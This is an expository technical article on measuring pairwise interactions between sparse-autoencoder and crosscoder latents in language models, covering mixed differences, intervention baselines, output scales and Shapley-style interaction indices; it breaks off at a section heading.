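# Measuring pairwise interactions between the internal features of neural networks

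## What a pairwise attribution measures

Feature attribution methods explain a number that a trained neural network outputs, such as the probability that a sentence is positive. They divide that number among features, which are parts of the input or of the network's internal state, according to how much each contributed. Most of these methods give each feature one score. Pairwise methods also score pairs, and a pair's score measures how much the combined effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The idea comes from game theory, and machine-learning researchers applied it to inputs such as words and pixels. More recently, a few studies have applied it to units that interpretability researchers extract from inside language models.

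### Scores for single features

A first-order attribution gives feature i a single score φᵢ, its share of the output. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from a widely used gradient method, Integrated Gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ (all zeros, say) to the actual input x and accumulates the gradient of the output f along the way:

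φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Attribution inside a language model usually starts with an intervention. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) set an internal unit to another value, such as zero, and record the change in the model's output. Doing this separately for every unit takes too much computation, so they approximate each output change by multiplying the gradient by the change in the unit. The simplest version needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all units at once.

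Under the sum rule, the scores add up to the output on one input. They predict the output for other combinations of the same features only if each feature has the same effect whatever else is present. Janizek and colleagues give an example where this condition fails, a network with two on/off features whose output is high when exactly one of them is on. With the all-zeros baseline, Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero when both are on, just as it does when both are off. These scores correctly add up to the output of zero, but they don't show that each feature raises the output alone and cancels the other's effect when both are on.

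### The game and the mixed difference

Measuring the departure from additivity requires outputs for several combinations of features. Take a set N of features, the players. For every subset S of N (a coalition), let v(S) be the model's output when the features in S keep their values and the rest of N goes to the baseline. The function v is the game. For two players i and j, and a background S that contains neither, the mixed difference is

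Δᵢⱼv(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Regrouping the terms shows that the mixed difference is also the effect of adding i when j is present minus the effect of adding i when j is absent. It is zero when the effects of i and j add on that background. Three two-player games with an empty background cover the basic cases.

| Game | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Mixed difference |
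|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

The last two rows show why single scores fall short. In both games the total is 1 and the players are interchangeable, so any method that divides up the total and treats interchangeable players alike must give each of them ½. The first-order scores are then identical for a pair in which each player is useless without the other and a pair in which either player would do. The mixed difference has opposite signs. (For the counterexample of Janizek and colleagues, scaled to outputs of 0 and 1, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.)

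The sign is easy to misread because many experiments start from the intact model and remove parts of it. In the OR game, removing either player alone leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1. In the AND game, removing either player or both lowers the output by 1. The mixed difference is therefore negative when the joint drop is larger than the sum of the single drops, and positive when it is smaller.

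*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a case of the OR kind in the language model GPT-2 small. The task is to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the components are attention heads, which copy information from one word to another. Three primary heads do most of the name copying, and other heads back them up. Removing the three primary heads lowers the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing all eleven primary and backup heads lowers it by 1.30, which is 0.63 more than the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. For a random set of heads of the same size, the effects are roughly additive. The 0.63 gap combines interactions between pairs with those among larger groups of heads, but it is in the direction that backups should produce.

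With more than two players, a pair's mixed difference can depend on which other players are present. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three players are present. Without the third player, the first two form an AND game, and their mixed difference is +1. With the third player present, either of them is enough, and their mixed difference is −1. An interaction index combines these values into one score, and a plain average would give this pair zero.

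### Latents and the dictionaries that supply them

A typical transformer language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, called its activation, which each layer updates in turn. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers use many neurons to transform each token's vector separately. Individual neurons rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a dictionary, to rewrite the activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. The dictionary's units are called latents.

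The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the basic kind. It rebuilds the activation x of one layer as

x = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) dᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here zᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i on the current token, which is zero for most latents, and dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, which is the same for all tokens. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Training keeps both the error and the number of active latents small. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Crowdworkers rated these latents as more interpretable than neurons. About 100 nodes, including both latents and error terms, accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it.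 Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favors the latents, because each error term counts as one node but is a whole vector.

A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it substitutes for the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies one to prompts that the model must continue with a later year than the one given. A few latents activate on years within certain ranges and raise the scores of the years that follow. The paper measures this effect with direct logit attribution, the amount by which one latent raises the score of one output token, which is again a first-order attribution. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent contributes to the outputs of several later MLP layers.

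A crosscoder, which Anthropic (2024) introduced, has a single set of latents for several layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes its two steps as

u(x) = σ(Σₗ Wˡ_enc aˡ(x) + b_enc), and then aˡ(x) ≈ Wˡ_dec u(x) + bˡ_dec for every layer l

The crosscoder encodes the activations aˡ of all the layers into one vector u of latent activations, using a function σ that keeps only a few of them above zero. Each layer has its own decoder matrix, so a crosscoder latent has one activation but a separate decoder direction in every layer. Some variants predict later layers from earlier ones; the variant in that study reconstructs the same layers it takes as input. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) notes that researchers also train crosscoders across two models, for instance to compare a pretrained model with its chat-tuned version.

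### Why a linear decoder does not make effects add

The SAE formula describes an activation as a sum over latents, but the latents' effects on the output need not add, because the rest of the network processes the activation first. *MinShap* (2026), which scores single latents by keeping and zeroing them, treats latents as approximately additive, while allowing that remaining interactions may break the assumption.

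Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, make the point precise. They choose a set of active latents on a prompt, keep a coalition S of them, and subtract the contributions of the others from the activation:

h(S) = h⁰ + Σ_{i ∈ S} zᵢdᵢ

The vector h⁰ holds everything that stays fixed, including the reconstruction error. The remaining layers map h(S) to an output, and v(S) is one number taken from that output, so v(S) is a function of h(S). If that function is affine, v(S) = c + w·h(S), then adding latent i to any coalition changes v by zᵢ(w·dᵢ). This change does not depend on the coalition, so every mixed difference is zero. Any non-zero mixed difference must come from a non-linear step after the dictionary's layer.

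A single MLP neuron can produce an interaction between two latents. Many neurons apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron has a bias of −1 and each latent adds 1 to its input, its output is ReLU(−1) = 0 with neither latent, ReLU(0) = 0 with only one, and ReLU(1) = 1 with both, which is the AND game. If the bias is +1, each latent subtracts 1, and the result is one minus the neuron's output, then the result is 0 with neither latent and 1 with one or both, which is the OR game.

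Normalisation makes latents interact even when they share no neuron. Before most layers, a transformer divides the activation by a measure of its size. Suppose the fixed part of the activation has length 4, the first latent adds 3 in the direction that affects the output, and the second adds 12, with all three directions perpendicular. After division by the vector's length, the first latent contributes 3/5 = 0.6 without the second and 3/13 ≈ 0.23 with it. The second has no effect on its own, but the mixed difference is about −0.37. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, has a similar effect. The proportions sum to one, so a latent that raises the weight on one token lowers the weight on the others.

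How much this matters in a given model has to be measured. Ma and colleagues found a departure from additivity in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task that they tried, though many of the departures were small. In artificial affine controls, the departure was zero to numerical precision. A method can also build in linearity. The attribution graphs on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread represent the direct effects between latents as linear for one specific input, which makes them easy to trace but doesn't show what those effects would be on another input.

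*PolySAE* (2026) instead changes the dictionary by adding products of latents to the decoder, so that a latent for "coffee" and one for "star" together contribute something related to Starbucks that neither contributes alone. These product terms describe how two latents combine in the activation, whereas a pairwise attribution measures how their combination affects the output. An interaction in the activation can differ from the one in the output for the same reason that a linear decoder does not guarantee additive effects.

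### Two uses of "second-order"

Pairwise methods are often called second-order, after second derivatives. If features i and j change by small amounts δᵢ and δⱼ, the mixed difference of a smooth function f is approximately δᵢδⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, so the mixed derivative is the small-change version of the mixed difference. The second derivative in a single feature instead measures the curvature of that feature's effect. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, as a function of a single input latent, an output latent has a second derivative that is almost always near zero. This result does not show whether two input latents interact.

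Some interpretability papers use "order" to count steps along a path instead. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) studies a model that matches images with text. It defines a neuron's first-order effect as its direct contribution to the output and its second-order effect as the contribution that passes through later attention heads. Both effects concern a single neuron. From here on, "second-order" refers to pairs of features.

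### From game theory to latents

Statisticians have long separated the main effects of two factors from their interaction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) starts from the analysis-of-variance model, in which an outcome is the sum of a mean, a term for each factor, and a term γᵢⱼ for the combination. Game theorists developed a version for many players, the Shapley interaction index, for which Grabisch and Roubens (1999) gave axioms. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) expresses this index as a weighted average of the mixed differences over all backgrounds.

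Explanations of input features came next, by 2019 at the latest, although some accounts start in 2020. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) cites an application of the Shapley interaction index to decision trees. Janizek and colleagues then proposed Integrated Hessians, a gradient method for pairs, and compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". The model that correctly classified it as positive showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". The other model classified it as negative and showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In a film review from *Faith-Shap* (2022), the pair "blown" and "away" scores 0.293, twice the score of "blown" alone. Work on internal components followed, with *ProxySPEX* (2025) looking for interactions between attention heads, within and across layers.

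Substantial work on pairwise attribution for latents begins in 2026. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, dated 8 June 2026, states that nobody had previously applied standard measures of interaction attribution to SAE or crosscoder latents. This seems true of named indices such as those of Grabisch and Roubens, and the study computes one such index for crosscoder latents at individual neurons. Simpler pairwise measurements had appeared by April, when *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) scored pairs of cross-layer transcoder latents by their joint effect minus the two single effects, which is the mixed difference with nothing else kept. The study used positive scores to retain latents that looked weak on their own.

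A month before that, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed SAE latents two and three at a time from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. He had tested 20 pairs in an earlier companion study. In the later study, the joint effect on later latents was about 0.74 of the summed single effects for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, and as evidence that the model has no logical gates requiring several latents at once. But such a gate would produce a joint effect below the sum, as in the AND game, where removing both players does half as much damage as the two single removals added together. True backups would push the joint effect above the sum. His effects are standardised differences in later latents, so they match the game only loosely, but he cannot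 rule out the gates from these numbers.

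## Defining the intervention: which latents, which baseline, which output

Four choices determine the game v(S) on which an interaction index is computed: which latents are players, what happens to a removed player's contribution, which value the player takes instead, and which scalar output the experimenter measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score single features, concludes that an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices. For pairs, changing the baseline or output scale can reverse the sign of a mixed difference in the same network.

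### Players

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of latents, and a game with K players has 2ᴷ coalitions, so only a small number of latents can be players. Ma and colleagues work at one layer and one token position, and for each prompt they choose the K latents with the largest activations. They usually set K to 16, which gives 65,536 coalitions. A larger K defines a different game because each existing pair is also measured against coalitions that include the added latents. The measurements Ma and colleagues report do change with K.

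The size of an activation is only a rough guide to its effect, and so are statistics computed from activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that an activation-based statistic ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although removing the top-ranked latent changed the activation four times as much. They picked the example after their main analysis, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. Selecting latents by their individual effects instead would drop both players in the OR game, because removing either one alone from the intact model has no effect.

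With a zero baseline, a latent that is inactive on the prompt is not useful as a player. Its contribution zᵢdᵢ is already zero, so removing it leaves the activation unchanged, and every mixed difference that involves it is exactly zero. The game cannot show whether the latent would have mattered if it had been active, or whether its absence explains the output.

A game at the last token also leaves out latents that are active only on earlier words, even though attention can carry their influence forward. Guo and colleagues therefore remove a latent at every position after the first, which makes all its occurrences one player. Marks and colleagues instead treat each latent at each position as a separate node. This adds many more players, but it can reveal interactions between two words, including those between two occurrences of the same latent, which merging hides.

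When the players are in different layers, removing an early latent changes the later ones, so the experimenter has to choose whether to recompute the later latents or hold them fixed. Suppose latent A affects the output only by activating latent B in a later layer, and the output is 1 when B is active. If B is recomputed, removing either latent gives 0, and the pair forms an AND game with a mixed difference of +1. If the experimenter instead holds B at its original activation whenever B isn't removed, removing A has no effect, and the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The first result reflects A's effect through B, while the second shows that B's effect doesn't depend on A once B's activation is fixed. Even a single crosscoder latent poses the same problem, because it has a decoder direction in every layer. Subtracting its contribution from an early layer already changes the later activations,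 so subtracting its contribution from the later layers too can remove the same information twice.

Players can also be steering directions, which the experimenter adds to the activation. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions for the language model Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer between 12 and 30 and each with its own fixed strength. Here the empty coalition is the unmodified model, and the full coalition is the model with all 16 additions. A direction can be a player even on prompts where its latent is inactive, but the score then describes the effect of the addition, not of anything the model computed on that prompt. The experimenter must also choose the strengths. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) instead removes latents from an image model, because removal has no strength to tune.

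### What stays in place when a latent goes

Written as a subtraction from the intact activation x, the intervention of Ma and colleagues, with its fixed remainder h⁰, becomes

h(S) = x − Σ_{i ∈ N∖S} zᵢdᵢ

When every player is kept, the sum is empty, so h(N) = x and v(N) is the original model's output. Some SAEs are trained on rescaled activations. In the image study, for example, a mean is subtracted from each token and the result is divided by a constant α before it enters the SAE, so removing latent i means subtracting αzᵢdᵢ from the original token.

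An alternative is to rebuild the activation from the kept latents alone:

h_rec(S) = Σ_{i ∈ S} zᵢdᵢ

Substituting the SAE's decomposition of x into the first formula shows what the second one leaves out:

h(S) − h_rec(S) = b + ε(x) + Σ_{i ∉ N} zᵢdᵢ

The missing terms are the decoder's constant b, the reconstruction error and all active latents outside the chosen set. If we restored b and made every active latent a player, the error would still be missing. The value of the full coalition, v(N), would then be the model's output when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation.

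Marks and colleagues tested circuits with and without their error terms. Removing the errors in the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and updates, severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. Removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

Leaving out the fixed content can also create an interaction. Suppose the rest of the activation adds 2 to the input of the neuron with bias −1, to which each of two latents adds 1. With this content, the neuron outputs 1 with neither latent, 2 with one and 3 with both, so the effects add. Without it, the outputs are 0, 0 and 1, and the same pair forms an AND game. Normalisation distorts the result further, because it rescales a latent kept alone to about the same length however active it was. Keeping the remainder fixed is therefore better for studying the model itself,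 while rebuilding from the subset suits a study of the dictionary as a substitute for the model.

### Which value replaces the latent

Subtracting the whole contribution sets a removed latent to zero. More generally, the experimenter gives it a replacement value rᵢ:

h(S) = x − Σ_{i ∈ N∖S} (zᵢ − rᵢ)dᵢ

A mean baseline sets rᵢ to the latent's average activation over a set of reference prompts. Marks and colleagues use this baseline to test a circuit, computing the average separately for each token position. To find the circuit, they use a counterfactual baseline, which sets rᵢ to the latent's activation on a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The teachers" instead of "The teacher". This baseline excludes latents with the same activation on both prompts, since removing them changes nothing. It also includes some latents that a zero baseline excludes. For example, a latent for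 plural nouns may be inactive on the first prompt and active on the second, so "removing" it switches it on.

The AND neuron from earlier, with output ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), is enough to show how much the baseline matters. Suppose its two latents both equal 1 on half of all prompts, including the current one, and both equal 0 on the other half.

| Replacement for a removed latent | Neither kept | First only | Second only | Both kept | Mixed difference |
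|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Value from a random prompt, drawn separately for each latent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Values from one random prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Value from a random prompt on which any kept latent has its current value | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The interaction vanishes under the mean baseline because that baseline uses a value that neither latent ever takes. Resampling, which draws values from other prompts, gives a different result. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many activations. The two methods agree when the effects are linear, but a study of interactions cannot assume linearity.

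The last row uses what Sarpong and Commey call a conditional value function, which draws the missing features from cases that match the present ones. The rows above it choose the replacement without using the kept latents. Conditional and unconditional versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent. Here, one kept latent implies that the other was active, so keeping either has the same effect as keeping both, and the pair resembles an OR game. A conditional baseline produces more realistic activations, but its score mixes the network's computation with correlations in the data. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) reports the argument that removing a feature should break its dependence on the others. That argument is convincing when the aim is to find out what the network computes.

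Jumelet and Zuidema also compared baselines on trained networks, with words and symbols as the features. Their results show that a good baseline for one network can be a poor one for another. They trained a small network to recognise correctly nested brackets, and scored how highly each method ranked the pairs that the grammar links, with 1 as a perfect score and about 0.5 as chance. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.555 with a zero baseline and 1.000 with a baseline that swaps each bracket for the other type. On a larger language model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable, the zero baseline gave this index its highest agreement with sentence structure, 0.746, compared with 0.668 for a padding token.

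### Activations that the model never produces

Much of the debate over baselines is about how far they move activations from their usual values. Zero is an arbitrary value for a model component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and it may not be neutral for the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean and resampled values, which stay closer to the usual activations. Both remove only information that varies across the reference prompts, so a mean over sentences with the same grammar preserves information about that grammar.

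The objection to zero is weaker for latents than for the attention heads and neurons that these papers discuss. Most latents are zero on most tokens, so zero is usually a latent's most common value, while its mean may be a small positive value that it rarely takes. However, setting a dozen strong latents to zero together may create an activation that no prompt produces. The mean is not always the milder baseline, either. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting internal units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses constants fitted to keep the model's loss as low as possible. In a coalition game, the experimenter would also have to decide whether to refit these constants for every coalition, since refitting would make the baseline depend on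 S.

Counterfactual values can also produce unnatural activations, even though each value comes from a real prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, √2·r from the centre. The same happens with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. A coalition that takes some latents from one prompt and some from another combines values in the same way. In practice, they found that several common interventions, and even plain SAE reconstructions, shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

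Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but it causes problems when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small network with three ReLU units whose total is positive for inputs of class A. The third unit is inactive on all real inputs of either class. When they add the average difference between the classes to an input of class B, the answer changes to A as intended, but in one of the two cases only the third unit causes the change. When measuring a pair of latents, if such a unit becomes active only when both latents are missing, its whole effect enters v(neither), and therefore the mixed difference, although the unit plays no part in the normal computation.

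An intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor indicator of whether it produced the intended answer through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, inactive on every test prompt, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. They tested how well distance identified the interventions that gave the intended answer through a planted pathway, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns, and never above 0.62 on any task. A better test holds later neurons within the ranges they show on natural inputs and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when just the combination of neuron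 activations was unusual.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one task, for a method that searches for an effective direction while avoiding the one the model normally uses. None of these experiments removed coalitions of latents, so the rates don't apply to pairwise scores, although the downstream test does. A pair with an unexpected score is worth rerunning with later neurons kept in range.

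### Which output, on which scale

The model's final layer gives every possible next token a score, called its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A common readout is the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. This equals the difference between their log probabilities, which Marks and colleagues use, because the softmax denominator is the same for both answers and cancels out. Ma and colleagues use logit differences for most tasks and the logit of a single token for factual prompts.

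Whether some pairs interact depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose only two answers are possible, so that a logit difference of ℓ gives the first answer the probability 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). Suppose also that two latents each add 2 to ℓ, whatever else is present. Their mixed difference in logits is always 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, with each term measured from the starting value of ℓ, but their mixed difference in probability depends on that starting value.

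| Starting logit | Neither | One latent | Both | Mixed difference in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |

The probability curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. From a starting logit of −4, the first latent moves the model towards the steep part, where the second has a larger effect. From 0, it moves the model towards the flat top, where the second has a smaller effect. Measured in probabilities, the latents therefore seem to reinforce each other in the first case and substitute for each other in the second, although their effects on the logit are the same in both. Effects can also add in probability but not in logits. If the probabilities are 0.1 with neither latent, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.5 with both, the mixed difference is zero in probability but about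 −0.50 in logits.

This problem also arises in regression. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that a zero interaction coefficient in a logit model doesn't imply zero interaction in probability. In epidemiology, *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) separates effects that add from effects that multiply, because a statistical interaction in a logistic model is evidence only that the effects don't multiply.

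Some interactions keep their sign under any increasing transformation of the output. For example, if the second latent raises the output without the first and lowers it with the first, the transformation preserves both directions, so the mixed difference stays negative. The pure AND and OR games also keep their signs. If a pair's interaction changes sign between logits and probabilities, there is therefore weaker evidence that the pair is a partnership or a redundancy inside the network.

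For effects on a specific answer, the logit difference is the best default. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives it the most weight when measures disagree. Probability can hide components that work against an answer, because a probability near zero has little room to fall. The choice of measure also matters for single effects. In the study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the ratio for the strength of effects at the last word of the subject was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that probabilities are useful because they compare the answer with all other tokens and have the same range in every model. It also notes that contributions to logits are additive only if one ignores the final normalisation, so a logit difference still contains interactions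 that arise there.

Other readouts can introduce interactions themselves. KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the original, and for small changes it grows roughly with the square of that distance. If removing one latent shifts a logit by a and removing the other shifts it by b, the mixed difference is proportional to (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab, even though the shifts add perfectly. Accuracy has a threshold, so two latents can each move the model toward the right answer but change the score only when combined, which looks like an AND game. The steering game of Ma and colleagues uses this kind of readout, averaged over 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Averaging softens the threshold but lets positive and negative interactions on different questions cancel.

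### What to state with a pairwise score

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report single-feature attributions. For a pair of latents, the authors should state at least the following:

- the model, the dictionary, and the layers and token positions of the intervention;
- the number of players, the rule that selected them, and whether one player covers a latent's occurrences at several positions;
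- what remains when a player is removed, including the reconstruction error and the unselected latents, and whether later latents may respond;
- the replacement value, with the reference prompts behind any mean, resampled or counterfactual baseline, and the strength of the removal or steering;
- the readout, its scale, and whether the score belongs to one prompt or to an average over many.

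## Choosing an index based on keeping and removing features

Even in a fixed game, a pair of latents has one mixed difference for each background, so with 16 players each pair has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 mixed differences. The main indices for combining them into one score are the Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. These give the same pair scores if players interact only two at a time, but they differ in how they treat interactions among larger groups.

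### Möbius coefficients

To compare the indices, it helps to break the game into parts that each belong to one exact set of players. The Möbius coefficient of a set T is

a(T) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S)

where |T| is the number of players in T. For a single latent, this is v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of keeping that latent alone. For a pair, it is the mixed difference on the empty background. For three players, it is the amount by which the third changes the mixed difference of the other two:

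a({i, j, k}) = Δᵢⱼv({k}) − Δᵢⱼv(∅)

A coalition's value is the sum of the coefficients of all its subsets, v(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} a(T). Each coefficient works like an AND, because a(T) enters the sum only when every member of T is present. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, use this property to reproduce a network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input with n parts. In their example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" make a joint contribution that disappears if any one of them is masked. Most coefficients in their networks were close to zero, and 10 to 100 coefficients were usually enough to approximate the outputs.

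In the two-player AND game, the only non-zero coefficient is +1 for the pair. In the OR game, each player has +1 and the pair has −1. The game that pays 1 when at least two of three players are present has +1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. In general, a pair's mixed difference adds up the coefficients of the pair and of every larger set that the background completes:

Δᵢⱼv(S) = Σ_{R ⊆ S} a(R ∪ {i, j})

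The pair's own Möbius coefficient could serve as its score, but it measures only how the pair interacts when every other player is absent. Reading all the coefficients instead is impractical when latents are redundant. If any one of 16 latents is enough to produce the output, all 65,535 non-empty sets of latents have a coefficient of +1 or −1, even though the rule is simple.

### Four ways to weight the backgrounds

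Each index is a weighted average of a pair's mixed differences,

I(i, j) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i, j}} w(s) Δᵢⱼv(S)

where s is the number of players in the background S and the weights over all backgrounds add up to 1. In the table, the last three columns give the total weight on backgrounds of a certain size when K = 16, so that each pair has 14 other players.

| Index | Weight w(s) of one background | None of the 14 present | 7 present | All 14 present |
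|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | s!(K − s − 2)! / (K − 1)! | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 / 2^(K − 2) | 0.006% | 20.9% | 0.006% |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 2 s!(K − s − 1)! / K! | 12.5% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 6 (s + 1)!(K − s − 1)! / (K + 1)! | 2.2% | 9.4% | 2.2% |

The Shapley interaction index builds on the Shapley value, which is the average change in output when a player joins, over all the orders in which the players could join. The index for players i and j is the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. It gives every background size the same total weight.

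The Banzhaf interaction index makes the same comparison but takes a plain average over coalitions, which is equivalent to including each of the other players by a coin toss. Most coalitions therefore contain about half of the other players, so the intact model and the model with every other player removed barely affect the score.

The order-two Shapley-Taylor index divides the total output among single latents and pairs only. A single latent's score is its effect when added alone, v({i}) − v(∅). To compute a pair's score, one adds the latents in a random order, takes the pair's mixed difference with the latents that came before both members as the background, and averages over orders. Small backgrounds receive more weight because one member of the pair often comes early.

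Faith-Shap looks for the single and pair scores that together best approximate the whole game,

v(S) ≈ E(∅) + Σ_{i ∈ S} E(i) + Σ_{{i, j} ⊆ S} E(i, j)

It requires an exact match for the empty and full coalitions, and the closest possible match, under a certain weighting, for all other coalitions.

The four indices also differ in how they weight p, the probability of keeping each of the other players. At p = 0, the expected mixed difference is the pair's Möbius coefficient, and at p = 1 it is the mixed difference in the intact model. Banzhaf uses p = ½. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that the Shapley interaction index is the plain average over all p from 0 to 1. Shapley-Taylor weights the average by 2(1 − p), which favors small p, and Faith-Shap weights it by 6p(1 − p), which favors p near ½.

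In the game that needs two of three players, the expected mixed difference is 1 − 2p, which averages to zero under the three symmetric weightings and to 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* treats the zero as a defect of the Shapley interaction index, arguing that a majority game consists entirely of interaction. But the zero arises only because the mixed difference is 1 without the third player and −1 with that player, and equal weights cancel the two, as noted earlier. Shapley-Taylor gets 1/3 by giving the background without the third player twice as much weight, though neither score shows that the sign changes.

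### Where interactions among three or more players go

When p is the probability of keeping each other player, a coefficient a(T) enters the pair's mixed difference with probability p^(t − 2), where t is the number of players in T. Averaging over p turns every index into a sum of Möbius coefficients:

I(i, j) = Σ_{T ⊇ {i, j}} c(t) a(T)

| Index | Share c(t) | Pair itself | Triple | Four players | Sixteen players |
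|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1 / (t − 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.067 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 / 2^(t − 2) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.00006 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 / (t(t − 1)) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.008 |
| Faith-Shap | 6 / (t(t + 1)) | 1 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 0.022 |

All four indices count the pair's own coefficient in full and add a share of every larger set that contains the pair.

With a maximum order of two, Shapley-Taylor divides the Möbius coefficient of each larger set equally among the set's pairs and gives none of it to single players. More generally, it assigns all larger interactions to sets of the maximum order. If the experimenter raises that order from two to three, each pair's score becomes its own Möbius coefficient, and the coefficients of larger sets go to triples instead. Pair scores can therefore change substantially even though the network and the game stay the same.

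Faith-Shap spreads a larger interaction over both pairs and single players. Its single scores at order two are

E(i) = a({i}) − Σ_{T ∋ i, t ≥ 3} [2(t − 2) / (t(t + 1))] a(T)

so a positive interaction among three or more players raises the pair scores and lowers the single scores.

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices don't depend on a maximum order. They also don't divide a larger interaction among its pairs, so they can count it several times. If the output is 1 only when all 16 latents are present, the Shapley interaction index gives each of the 120 pairs 1/15, for a total of 8. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* calls this inflation and shows that it grows with the size of the interaction.

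### The axioms each index keeps

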